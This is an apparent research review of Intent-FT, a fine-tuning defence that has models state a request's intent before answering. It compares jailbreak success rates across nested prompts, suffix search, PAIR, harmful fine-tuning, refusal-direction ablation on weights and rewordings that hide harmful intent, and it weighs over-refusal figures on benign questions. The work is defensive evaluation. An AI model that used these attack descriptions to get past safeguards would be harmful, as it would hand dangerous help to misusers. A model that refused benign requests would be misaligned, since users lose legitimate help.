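Other researchers' results only partly support this choice. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), GCG succeeded on 20% of requests to Qwen-2.5, 22% to Llama-3.1 and 0% to GPT-4.1. But *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 64% success rate for GCG on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An attack's strength depends heavily on the set-up, so the 50% rule could have excluded an attack that works well in another set-up.

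The rule also doesn't explain why ReNeLLM, which nests the request inside another task, was left out. In *Friend or Foe*, it was the most successful attack on Qwen-2.5 (100%) and Llama-3.1 (85%), and it reached 55% on GPT-4.1. ReNeLLM would not have been fully held out, because WildJailbreak contains some nested requests, but it would have been a harder test than DeepInception.

Leaving out weak attacks could also hide cases where fine-tuning makes a model more vulnerable. Refusal training, for example, raised PAIR's success on Llama from 88% to 98%. An attack that rarely works on the original model might likewise work more often on the fine-tuned one. This is plausible for encoded requests, because all 100 harmful records are in fluent English.

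None of the attacks targeted the trace, where the model states a goal before answering. PAIR can adapt to the model to some extent, since the attacker sees each response and its score, but the researchers did not tell the attacker about this step or ask it to make the goal look harmless.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes two ways of making a model treat a plain and a disguised request alike. It tests both on five reasoning models, using only about 100 pairs of requests for training, the same number as for Intent-FT. One method blocked nearly all attacks on most of the models, whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive. The other lost much of its protection when the attacks were adaptive. A defence trained on 100 pairs can therefore do well against fixed prompts and still be weak against adaptive ones, and we can't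 tell from Yeo and colleagues' tests whether this is true of Intent-FT.

### Attackers who change the model

To test harmful fine-tuning, in which the requests are not disguised, Yeo and colleagues took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and paired them with a jailbroken Llama's compliant answers, using only those the judge had scored 10. They also added 10 safety examples, each a harmful request with a safe answer, as an easy extra protection. For Intent-FT, the safe answers included intent traces.

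After training on this mixture, the original Llama had an attack success rate (ASR) of 71% and the original Qwen 70%. With Intent-FT, the ASR was 0% on both models. Intention Analysis (62% on Llama and 54% on Qwen) and refusal training (60% and 65%) gave little protection. Backdoor-Align did well, with 1% on Llama and 11% on Qwen.

The 0% is hard to credit to intent deduction. The software adds the opening tag to every request at test time, so if only the 10 safety examples contained that tag, the model could have learned to refuse when it sees the tag and comply otherwise. Backdoor-Align, the only other defence that held up, works this way, with a secret string in place of the tag. A test without the tag after harmful fine-tuning would settle this, but Yeo and colleagues don't report one.

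The protection also depends on someone other than the attacker controlling the training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can add 10 safety examples to a customer's data, but an attacker fine-tuning a downloaded model would leave them out.

An attacker who has a model's weights can try to jailbreak it without further training. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, largely controls whether it refuses. Yeo and colleagues estimated this direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from the Intent-FT models led to far fewer harmful answers than removing it from the original models. A cruder method, subtracting twice the direction at one layer, still jailbroke the Intent-FT models on a significant share of requests.

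Yeo and colleagues argue that the blunter method at least makes the model less useful to a criminal. They tested this with 300 questions per field from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. On biology, Intent-FT Llama fell from 70.3% to 60.7% under the blunter method, while the original Llama rose from 70.7% to 74.3% under the milder one. But the two models received different treatments, so the drop may come from the blunter method rather than from Intent-FT. Yeo and colleagues concede that the reduction in harm is limited.

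### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

A company would have to keep Intent-FT on for every request, so any loss of general ability would affect all users. Yeo and colleagues measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table gives the original models' accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points under each defence.

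| Model | Defence | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 86.9 | 85.1 | 32.8 |
| | Intention Analysis | −4.1 | −6.0 | −3.1 |
| | Refusal training | −3.1 | −6.3 | −1.6 |
| | Intent-FT | −4.8 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 89.1 | 87.7 | 31.7 |
| | Intention Analysis | −0.6 | −3.8 | 0.0 |
| | Refusal training | −1.6 | +0.2 | +2.9 |
| | Intent-FT | 0.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
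| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 93.8 | 92.3 | 61.8 |
| | Intention Analysis | +1.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| | Refusal training | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| | Intent-FT | +0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

On Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini, the changes with Intent-FT are small enough to be noise. On Llama, Intent-FT lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 4.8 points, more than any other defence except Backdoor-Align, which lowered it by 6.9. That is a noticeable loss for a small model, though on GSM8K Intent-FT lowered the score less than Intention Analysis and refusal training did. GPQA scores are not very informative for the two open models, since guessing among four options would give 25%.

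The WMDP results show a larger drop, which the researchers don't discuss as a drawback. Before any attack on the weights, Intent-FT Llama scored 47.0% on the chemistry questions, compared with 56.7% for the original. Its biology and cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The model may have refused some of the chemistry questions, which would count as wrong answers, or it may have become worse at chemistry. If it refused them, the drop might be welcome, but the refusals would also affect chemistry students.

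### Over-refusal

Yeo and colleagues show refusal rates on XSTest's 250 safe questions only in a bar chart. Intent-FT was the only defence that made both Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refuse fewer of these questions. The researchers do not claim this for Qwen. Refusal training substantially increased refusals, and Intention Analysis and Backdoor-Align had similar effects.

This is good evidence that the method doesn't make models more sensitive to alarming words, but XSTest doesn't show how they treat harmless requests set in an elaborate scenario. In one encouraging sample answer, Qwen declined to give a hacking plan requested as material for a novel, but offered general advice on cybersecurity themes and asked whether that would help. However, that request was an attack, and the researchers didn't try the same framing with a harmless one.

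### Replications and the nearest tests on other models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of Intent-FT or a test of it on a newer or larger model. The three models are small by current standards, and Yeo and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini over GPT-4.1 to save money.

Repeating the same tests on stronger models might not be very informative. *Friend or Foe* reports that, with no added defence, DeepInception succeeded on only 2% of requests on Claude-4 and 5% on a DeepSeek model. ReNeLLM succeeded on 25% and 75% on the same models, so a useful test would need attacks that succeed more often, like ReNeLLM.

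Wu and colleagues came closest to a replication. They trained the same Qwen and Llama models, along with a Mistral model, to state the plain request before answering. They started from 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones and put all of them through the same seven disguises. Each output restates the undisguised request between two markers, then gives the original model's answer to it. The outputs include no reasoning in between, so the model learns to recover the request but not to explain how. With some plain refusals added, the dataset has 5,750 examples, almost ten times as many as Intent-FT's.

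The model can't lower its loss by refusing whenever it sees a disguise, because harmless requests appear in every disguise too. Intent-FT's training data lacks this safeguard.

Wu and colleagues measured refusals on five reworded versions of SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. Training with stated intents raised the share of requests refused from 22.1% to 63.6% on Qwen, but only from 30.5% to 41.8% on Llama. Plain refusal training reached 36.0% on Qwen and 53.5% on Llama, where it beat training with stated intents.

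The side effects were also much larger than Yeo and colleagues report. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse, over-refusal rose from 25.7% to 69.7% on Qwen and from 30.9% to 67.4% on Llama. Llama's refusal rate on safe XSTest questions rose from 14.4% to 33.3%, whereas Yeo and colleagues found a decrease. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.2% to 50.7%.

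Wu and colleagues then developed two improved versions. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training that brings back the undisguised harmless requests. A-GCRT penalizes the model during training when its tendency to refuse varies between disguises of the same request. They tested both on 15 attack families absent from training. The average ASR on Qwen fell from 48.3% to 9.5% with WIFA-Boost and to 16.8% with A-GCRT. On Llama, it fell from 31.9% to 2.2% and 2.9%, respectively.

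Wu and colleagues also used GCG and random search to find new suffixes against each trained model. On Qwen, WIFA-Boost cut GCG's success from 64% to 8%, and A-GCRT cut it to 32%. This is the broadest published test of transfer for models that learned to state the plain request, and it includes the suffix attacks that Yeo and colleagues left out. But they ran these attacks only on the original models and the two improved versions. Without a model trained on the same disguised requests but no stated intents, we can't say how much the stated intents contributed.

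*Friend or Foe* reports another experiment with intent traces, which trained Qwen-2.5 on 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmful examples with an intent analysis before the answer, and the harmless ones use the same format. The attack makes small grammatical changes so that a harmful request looks like a general question. After training, its ASR fell from 86% to 25%, but refusals on XSTest rose from 4% to 25%. The harmful training examples seem to include the same kind of rewording, so the lower ASR shows that the model learned to handle an attack it had seen in training, which is not evidence of transfer.

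Both of these studies found a large rise in over-refusal, and both used a far higher proportion of harmful data than Intent-FT did. *Friend or Foe* used one harmless example for every harmful one and Wu and colleagues used about 1.6, while Intent-FT used five or ten. The wording of the traces may also matter. In the sample trace from *Friend or Foe*, the model suggests that an apparent general-knowledge question may have a harmful purpose, and a model that learns to write this about ordinary questions will refuse many of them. If either explanation is right, Intent-FT's low over-refusal depends on details of its dataset that a developer could easily get wrong.

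Prompting may be enough for some stronger models. Against the same rewording attack, prompting with Intention Analysis cut the attack success rate from 72% to 26% on GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 6% on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but only from 86% to 64% on Qwen-2.5. If models that already reason at length can deduce intentions when asked, fine-tuning them to do so would add less than it did for Qwen.

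For newer models, the closest evidence comes from a method that doesn't use intent traces. *Beyond Routine Compliance* trained reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions, few of which concerned safety. One example asked whether deleting all the wrong answers would make homework completely correct. On Qwen3-4B, the share of WildJailbreak prompts that led to a response the judge flagged fell from 82% to 64%, and XSTest refusals fell from 4% to 2%. On another jailbreak benchmark, Strata-Sword, the share of prompts that led to a flagged response rose slightly, from 38.4% to 39.6%.

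The result suggests that a habit of looking past the surface of a question can carry over to disguised requests without making a model more cautious in general. But the effect is modest, and the researchers note that they can't tell how much of it comes from the trick questions and how much from the training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen hints about each trick.

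## Checking what it was that transferred

Yeo and colleagues made three models harder to jailbreak with attacks absent from the training data, but they changed several things at once. An Intent-FT model is trained to state the goal of a request before answering, and its training data pairs disguised requests with refusals. It also opens every response the same way and runs with a system prompt that asks for safe answers. Any of these changes could lower the attack success rate (ASR), and most have little to do with a general skill at deducing intent.

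### Five rival explanations

Yeo and colleagues favour learned intent deduction as the explanation. On this view, the original model often mistakes the cover story for the real purpose, and training teaches it to look past the story. If so, the trained model should name the true goal behind an unfamiliar disguise in cases where the original model, when asked, names the wrong one. The trained model's response to the request should also depend on the goal it has stated.

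The original model may already recognise that a disguised request is harmful and comply anyway, in which case training would only have to connect that recognition to a refusal. Zhang and colleagues designed Intention Analysis on the assumption that models have an intrinsic ability to recognise intent. If this explanation is right, a few examples should be enough, and the gains should be largest on disguises that the original model could already see through.

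A model trained on 100 elaborate requests followed by refusals could learn to refuse disguised requests without deducing their intent. It would then refuse harmless requests in the same disguises, and it would refuse harmful ones even when it misidentified the goal in its trace.

Intent-FT could protect the model because its responses always start with a trace, whatever the trace contains, since many attacks try to control the first few words of the response. If so, Intent-FT should protect well against pre-filled answers and rules that forbid refusal phrases, but little against a request that another model has rewritten to look harmless. Any other fixed passage should also work as well as an intent trace.

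The safety reminder in the system prompt could also explain the model's resistance to attacks. If so, a model trained with the same prompt but no harmful records should already resist them.

Several of these explanations could be true together, to different degrees for different attack families. If the defence relies on the model's existing ability to recognise harmful intent, it will fail on disguises that completely fool the original model. If the examples instead made the model more suspicious in general, the defence will carry over widely, but the model will also refuse more harmless requests from users who write fiction or mention their job.

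### Training with no harmful records

Yeo and colleagues trained several versions of Llama on the same 500 benign records and between 0 and 100 harmful ones. With no harmful records, the model still learned to write a trace before each answer and had the system prompt, but it gave harmful answers at a high rate. So neither a fixed opening nor the safety reminder is enough alone. Reminders alone are also weak in the main results. With Self-Reminder, which puts reminders around the request, PAIR still had an ASR of 48% on Llama and 97% on Qwen.

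The reminder and the fixed opening could both still contribute once the training data includes harmful records. For example, the model might learn to associate the reminder with refusing. The evidence for the fixed opening is strongest on pre-filled answers, where the opening tag accounts for some of the resistance. *STAR-S* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models on safety rules, gives some outside evidence. It reports that removing the method's reasoning prefix led to more unsafe responses under jailbreak attacks. Yeo and colleagues don't separate attack families when they discuss the version trained only on benign records, so that version may have resisted pre-filled answers but failed against all other attacks.

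The result also shows that stating a request's intention is not enough. A model that has learned to do this only on plain requests would probably restate a disguised request's cover story, as Qwen did under Intention Analysis.

Harmfulness fell steadily as the researchers added harmful records, and 60 were enough for a robust defence. That small number is easier to explain if the model already recognised and suspected disguises than if it learned a difficult ability from scratch. The researchers reported this trend only for Llama.

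### Copying traces into untrained models

For a more direct test, Yeo and colleagues collected the PAIR prompts that had earned the maximum harmfulness score on each original model. They had the Intent-FT models write traces for these prompts, then gave the original models the prompts with the traces added as context. Without traces, the ASR on these prompts was 100% by construction, since every prompt had already worked and the models always chose their most likely next token.

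The traces protected GPT-4.1-mini almost completely and Llama substantially, but helped Qwen only a little. Traces written by one model also protected another, so the protection doesn't depend on the traces being in a model's own writing style.

For Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, this is good evidence that the content of the trace matters. The original models had no training that tied traces to refusals, and the trace was in the prompt rather than at the start of the response, so a fixed opening can't explain the effect. But words in the traces such as "disguised" might prompt a refusal whatever the stated goal. PAIR also tunes its prompts to one model, so almost any extra text might have broken some of them. Adding a neutral passage of the same length would have measured this, but the researchers don't report such a test. Similar traces left most of Qwen's jailbreaks working, which suggests that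 disruption from extra text doesn't fully explain the effect on the other two models.

Qwen's result is a problem for the simplest version of the transfer hypothesis, in which stating the plain request is enough to make the model refuse. The original Qwen gave no fully harmful answers to plain requests, but it still complied with disguised ones when the goal was written out for it. The prompt still contained the attack, with its persona, urgency and demands about the form of the answer. Qwen's compliance looks more like a result of competing objectives than a failure to recognise harm.

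Yeo and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's weaker initial safety, citing its higher ASRs without a defence. But those ASRs don't distinguish it from GPT-4.1-mini, where PAIR succeeded about as often and DeepInception more often. Fine-tuning supplied most of what Qwen lacked, since PAIR failed on most requests against the Intent-FT version. Qwen seems to have needed the training loss term for the answer given the trace as much as the term for the trace itself.

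### Recognising harm without acting on it

Other experiments support this split between recognition and action. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activations of three small chat models, two from the Llama family and one Qwen. They looked at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the input, the activations for requests the model would refuse resembled one another whether or not the requests were harmful.

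To check that harmfulness and refusal were different signals, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing the activations for harmless requests in the harmfulness direction began to flip the answers to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". So the refusal signal can change without changing the model's judgement of harm.

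They then measured both signals on successful jailbreaks. Searched suffixes and hand-written templates lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewordings could make the model represent the request as harmless. On each model, a detector based only on the harmfulness signal caught at least 91% of the successful suffix attacks, but between 42% and 75% of the persuasive ones. It caught 100% of the successful template attacks on both Llama models and 54% on Qwen.

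This is consistent with models already recognizing some attack families, and they may have learned to deduce intent in others. If Intent-FT only taught models to use recognition they already had, it should do worse against fluent rewording, such as PAIR's, than against Adaptive Attack's template and suffix. It did on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, but on Qwen it did worse against Adaptive Attack. The comparison is rough because the two attacks had very different budgets.

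Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, claim more generally that refusal-trained models already have the safety knowledge they need. They sampled many responses to each jailbreak prompt and kept the best. On a collection of hand-written jailbreaks, a refusal-trained Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 45.5% when it gave only its most likely response and 5.0% with 64 samples. On persuasive attacks the ASR fell from 92% to 32%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with a 5% chance of refusing would refuse at least once in 64 independent attempts 96% of the time. An occasional refusal shows that the model can refuse the prompt, but not that it reliably recognises the harm.

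Their ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes) is more useful here. One version of the model learned to reason step by step about plain harmful requests before refusing them. Its ASR on the hand-written jailbreaks was 30.0%, almost the same as the 31.5% of a model that learned only to refuse. Adding self-criticism and a safety score (0 to 1) to the reasoning cut the ASR to 11.0%. In one output, this version gave its own reasoning the lowest score and complied anyway, in the persona the attack asked for. Requiring the answer to follow from the score cut the ASR to 4.5%. The sample refusals of Intent-FT models also tie the answer to the reasoning, opening with "Based on the deduced intentions", which may explain some of what Qwen gained from training.

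### The refusal direction

Yeo and colleagues also looked for changes inside the Intent-FT models, using the refusal direction. To find it, they ran a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones through the model, recorded the activations $z^l(x)$ at each layer $l$, and took the difference between the two averages:

$$v^l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} z^l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} z^l(x).$$

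Each layer gives one candidate, and the researchers kept the one that left the fewest refusals when used in an attack. It came from layer 11 in Llama and layer 14 in Qwen. With $\hat v = v/\lVert v \rVert$, the standard way to remove the direction from an activation $z$ is

$$z' = z - (\hat v \cdot z)\,\hat v,$$

which leaves everything else in $z$ unchanged. (The version printed in the Intent-FT paper subtracts a single number, probably by mistake.)

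This difference between the averages was smaller in the Intent-FT models, and removing it did less damage there. To find out why, the researchers swapped the directions. Removing the Intent-FT direction from an original model rarely jailbroke it, while removing the original direction still gave a high ASR. Their description implies that the original direction had this effect on the Intent-FT model too. If so, the old refusal mechanism was still there after training, and the Intent-FT direction no longer matched it.

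The likely reason is that the model no longer decides at the first word whether to refuse. The researchers used the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into the words they make most likely. In the original Llama, harmful requests made "cannot" and "I" likely, as in a refusal, while harmless ones made "Here" likely. In the Intent-FT version, both kinds of request made "first", "the" and "to" likely, which are common openings for a trace. Since every response now begins the same way, the signal that used to separate a refusal from an answer has little effect at that point.

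However, Yeo and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable under principal component analysis, which projects the activations onto the few directions along which they vary most. They conclude that the distinction is now spread over several directions. Or the averages may have moved closer together while the requests within each group became less scattered, which would keep the groups just as separate.

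These findings agree with those of Zhao and colleagues, since training seems to have weakened an early refusal signal and left the recognition of harm in place. They are weak evidence that the model learned to deduce intent, because any defence that gives every response the same opening would probably weaken the direction in the same way. The logit-lens test also used plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which the original models already recognise as harmful. If the projection used the same requests, it shows only that training did not erase existing recognition. Showing that training added any would require comparing disguised harmful requests with harmless ones in the same disguises, before and after training.

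### The missing control

The missing control is a model trained on the same disguised requests as Intent-FT, with refusals but no traces. Without it, nobody can separate the two parts of the gap between refusal training on plain requests and Intent-FT:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ASR}_{\text{plain, refusal}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{disguised, trace}} ={}& \left(\text{ASR}_{\text{plain, refusal}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{disguised, refusal}}\right)\\
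&+ \left(\text{ASR}_{\text{disguised, refusal}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{disguised, trace}}\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

For PAIR on Llama, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 79 points, from 98% to 19%. The drop from 98% to the control's ASR is the effect of seeing disguised requests, and the drop from there to 19% is the effect of the traces. Nobody has measured the control's ASR. If it were 25%, the disguises would account for 73 of the 79 points, but if it were 90%, the traces would account for 71.

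The closest substitute for the missing control is the experiment on a pretrained Llama, in which the version trained with traces resisted PAIR much better than a comparison version trained without them. But Yeo and colleagues describe the comparison version only as trained without intentions and "similar to Safety-FT". Safety-FT used plain harmful requests, so the comparison version may not have seen any disguised requests either. The experiment supplies the missing control, for one model and one attack, only if the comparison version did see them. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the main results.

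### The same control in other studies

Two related papers cover parts of the comparison. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing either the safety reasoning or the multiple variants of each question from training raised the ASR. The variants mattered most against attacks that manipulate the context, for instance by forbidding refusals, and the reasoning mattered most against requests translated into other languages. *RAJ-PGA* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained on safe responses alone resisted attacks better than models without safety training, but worse than models trained on the reasoning as well.

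Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing control in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 hand-written jailbreak templates. Each training set contained 1,000 of the resulting disguised prompts and 100 harmless XSTest questions. One version of each model learned to give a fixed refusal with an empty reasoning passage. Another learned to reason briefly about safety before answering, and a third to check the request against eight categories of harm. The table shows the ASR (%) on 50 held-out harmful questions, under PAIR except in the last column.

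| Model | No safety fine-tuning | Refusals only | Short reasoning | Harm checklist | Refusals only, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66 | 64 | 16 | 0 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82 | 50 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 | 38 | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 0 |

On the three distilled models, training on traces cut PAIR's success far more than training on refusals did. But the refusal-only versions of these models still complied with 26% to 62% of plain harmful requests. The training had not taught them to refuse reliably, which makes them a poor control for transfer. On Qwen3-14B, where refusal-only training did work on plain requests, it also protected against PAIR better than training on either kind of trace. However, it cut accuracy on a set of programming problems from 63.9% to 25.9%, possibly because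 the model had learned to skip its reasoning. None of the harmless training questions were disguised, so the model may just have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

The harm checklist worked about as well as the free-form reasoning, and neither requires the model to state the user's goal. So something in the traces helped these models, but not necessarily intent deduction. The content of the traces did matter. In some of them, a stronger model rejected the harmful request but hesitated over the framing, for example over whether to play the requested persona. Removing every other kind of flawed trace from a training set did not lower the attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the hesitant traces as well cut it from 45% to 21%, which a fixed opening with arbitrary content would not explain.

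Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 plain harmful requests, paired with either refusals or reasoning. On requests written in cipher, the ASR was 58% with refusals and 0% with reasoning. Under PAIR, it was 96% and 68%. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so learning to look for disguises can't explain these gains. However, *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that reasoning learned from plain requests protected against simple attacks much better than against WildJailbreak prompts, and that a larger set of similar reasoning data didn't help. It concludes that the training data needs adversarial examples.

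Suspicion does seem to play a part when the training data includes disguised prompts. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) compared two versions of a safety classifier trained on the same 1,000 examples, one with labels only and the other with a written reflection before each label. The version trained with reflection caught 92.1% of disguised harmful prompts, 7.6 points more than the labels-only version, but only 71.0% of its alarms on disguised prompts were correct, compared with 78.9%. On undisguised prompts, it raised slightly fewer false alarms and missed more harmful requests, so reflection had made it warier of disguised prompts in particular.

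### The explanations against the tests

The table compares the five explanations with the experiments on Intent-FT itself.

| Explanation | Benign traces alone leave harmfulness high | 60 harmful records are enough | Copied traces protect Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, but Qwen little | Refusal direction weakens, inputs stay separable | Pretrained Llama resists PAIR better with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
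| Learned intent deduction | Fits | Weak fit | Fits, except for Qwen | No bearing | Fits |
| Existing recognition | Fits | Fits | Fits, if Qwen lacked the link to refusal | Fits | Fits |
| Suspicion of disguises | Fits | Fits | Fits only if words such as "disguised" caused the refusals | No bearing | Depends on whether the comparison saw disguises |
| Fixed opening | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
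| Safety reminder | Does not fit | Does not fit | Poor fit | No bearing | No bearing |

The existing-recognition explanation fits every result, and learned deduction fits nearly as well. Existing recognition fits partly because it makes no firm prediction until someone measures what the original model recognises. Suspicion remains possible mainly because nobody has given an Intent-FT model harmless requests in the test disguises.

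### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate the explanations by training six versions of one model on the same harmful goals and harmless requests, for the same number of epochs. The harmless requests should include disguised ones.

- Disguised harmful requests with intent traces and refusals, as in Intent-FT
- Disguised harmful requests with refusals only
- Plain harmful requests with intent traces and refusals
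- Plain harmful requests with refusals only
- Disguised harmful requests with a passage of the same length that describes the topic and format but not the goal, followed by a refusal
- The Intent-FT version without the safety wording in the system prompt

They would test all six on several held-out attack families and on harmless requests in the same disguises. If refusals alone work as well as intent traces and the model also refuses the harmless requests, the improvement comes from general suspicion. If a passage about topic and format works as well as the intent trace, the improvement comes from writing an opening passage rather than from deducing intent. If removing the safety wording raises the ASR, that wording contributes to the defense.

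Distinguishing learned deduction from existing recognition requires one more measurement. The researchers would ask the original model to state the goal of each held-out prompt, and people who know the plain request would score its answers. They would score the goals stated in the trained model's traces the same way. If training taught deduction, the trained model should identify more goals correctly, and the ASR should fall most on the prompts where it improved. If training relied on existing recognition, accuracy should be similar before and after, and the ASR should fall on prompts that the original model already understood. The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues measured would be a useful second check, because a model might detect harm without being able to state it.

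Finally, the researchers should edit the traces before the model answers. In the invented café example, they would change the stated goal from getting ten fake reviews to getting a short story. A model that relies on its trace should then be more likely to write the reviews, while one that distrusts elaborate requests should still refuse. They would also pair a harmless request for a café story with a trace about fake reviews to see whether the model refuses it.

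## Requests worded so that the intent looks harmless

Most of the disguises discussed so far leave the harmful request somewhere inside the prompt. Zhang and colleagues built Intention Analysis for prompts in which a complicated scenario conceals a harmful question. The attack in *Friend or Foe* instead rewords the harmful request itself so that it reads as an ordinary question.

Requests worded to look harmless are the hardest case for the transfer hypothesis. They contain no cover story, so a model's learned ability to look past cover stories doesn't apply.

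### How models read the reworded requests

The researchers checked whether models could tell what such requests were for. They took 100 reworded requests from two public sets of harmful instructions and had GPT-4o write a multiple-choice question about each one. The model under test chose whether the user wanted to do something harmful, learn something general, or learn how to defend against the harm. It also answered questions about the plainly worded requests. The table gives the percentage of each answer.

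| Model | Plain requests: harmful | Reworded: harmful | Reworded: general enquiry | Reworded: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 99 | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 1 | 98 | 1 |

The rewording made the models stop detecting harm in the request, whereas in other attacks a model can detect the harm and comply anyway. In the suffix attacks that Zhao and colleagues studied, for example, the model's internal harm signal often stayed high while its refusal signal fell.

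If Intent-FT mainly connects a model's existing recognition of harmful intent to a refusal, it should do little against these requests, because the model recognizes almost no harmful intent in them. If it teaches the model to deduce intent, it might still help. Testing Intent-FT on such requests would help separate the two explanations, but Yeo and colleagues did not include an attack of this kind.

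The multiple-choice test did not let a model answer that the intent was unclear, which may be the most accurate answer. It also included no questions from people who were simply curious, so we can't tell whether the models would have read those differently.

### Defences by prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers then tried several defences. Paraphrasing rewrites the request before the model answers it, and SAGE has the model judge whether a request is safe before responding. They also wrote two prompts. In the intent prompt, they told the model to work out the true intent however the question was phrased, and to refuse detailed instructions if that intent was harmful. In the answer prompt, they told it to consider whether its answer could serve a harmful purpose, and if so to give only general information or decline. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, and refusals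 on XSTest where the researchers measured them.

| Defence | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | XSTest refusals, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 72 | 78 | 4 |
| Paraphrasing | 76 | 82 | 86 | – |
| Self-Reminder | 82 | 18 | 66 | – |
| SAGE | 30 | 72 | 34 | – |
| Intention Analysis | 64 | 26 | 6 | – |
| Intent prompt | 55 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Answer prompt | 40 | 50 | 44 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning with intent traces | 25 | – | – | 25 |

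No prompt worked well on all three models.

The 6% for Intention Analysis on DeepSeek-R1 means the model refused or deflected nearly all of the reworded requests, even though it took 98% of them to be general enquiries in the multiple-choice test. A reasoning model may deduce more when it can write freely than when it has to pick an option. But Intention Analysis also reminds the model about ethics, legality and safety policy, and Zhang and colleagues found that most of its protection survived when they replaced every stated intention with a wrong one. The 6% is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 deduced the intent behind the requests.

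The exact size of these reductions is also uncertain. The undefended rates of 86%, 72% and 78% are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for one type of rewording on 50 AdvBench requests, so the researchers probably tested the defences on that type alone. With 50 requests, an ASR of 6% has a 95% interval of about 2% to 16%. Each request would also count for 2 percentage points, so every ASR would be an even number. The 55% and 25% for Qwen are not, so they must come from other prompts, an average or a mistake. Even so, a fall from 86% to 25% is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

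Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* that attackers can mislead safeguards that rely on detecting intent.

### Whether the fine-tuning result is transfer

The fine-tuned Qwen is the closest thing to Intent-FT in this experiment. Its result counts as transfer only if its harmful training examples did not include the kind of rewording used in the test.

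The paper does not say whether they did, but its one sample analysis responds to a reworded request, so they probably didn't. In that case, a quarter of the attacks still worked on a model trained to recognize them.

The training also made the model refuse about 50 more of XSTest's 250 safe questions. XSTest is a reasonable check here because the attack also consists of short, plain questions, though it is a poor check on elaborate scenarios. The model seems to have become more likely to refuse questions that touch on anything harmful. The harmless half of the training data would not have discouraged this, since it consists of general instructions from AlpacaEval, few of which concern dangerous subjects.

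A proper test of transfer would take few resources. The paper defines five types of rewording, so researchers could hold out each type in turn, with a control and matching harmless questions. For a harder test, they could train only on buried requests, as Intent-FT does, and test on all five types.

### What one prompt can reveal

One objection to the whole experiment is that "general enquiry" may be the reasonable reading. The transfer hypothesis assumes that an attack turns a harmful request $q$ into a prompt $p$, and that a model can recover $q$ from $p$. That is plausible when $q$ is still inside $p$. When only the wording has changed, the same $p$ could also come from someone who only wants the information, and training cannot teach a model to distinguish the two intents from the text alone.

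Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly. If $h$ stands for a harmful purpose and $b$ for a benign one, then

$$\frac{P(h \mid p)}{P(b \mid p)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(b)} \times \frac{P(p \mid h)}{P(p \mid b)}.$$

The last ratio measures how much more likely people with a harmful purpose are to use that wording than other people are. It is high for an openly harmful request but close to 1 for a question anyone might ask, so the wording of such a question is almost no evidence of intent. Suppose one person in 1,000 who asks about a subject means harm. Even if such people were ten times as likely to choose that wording, the chance of a harmful purpose would be only about 1%, and a model that always answered "general enquiry" would be right about 99% of the time.

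The researchers count that answer as a misinterpretation because they know that each question started as a harmful request, but the model does not have this information. They acknowledge that models struggle to judge intent "without user context or interaction history".

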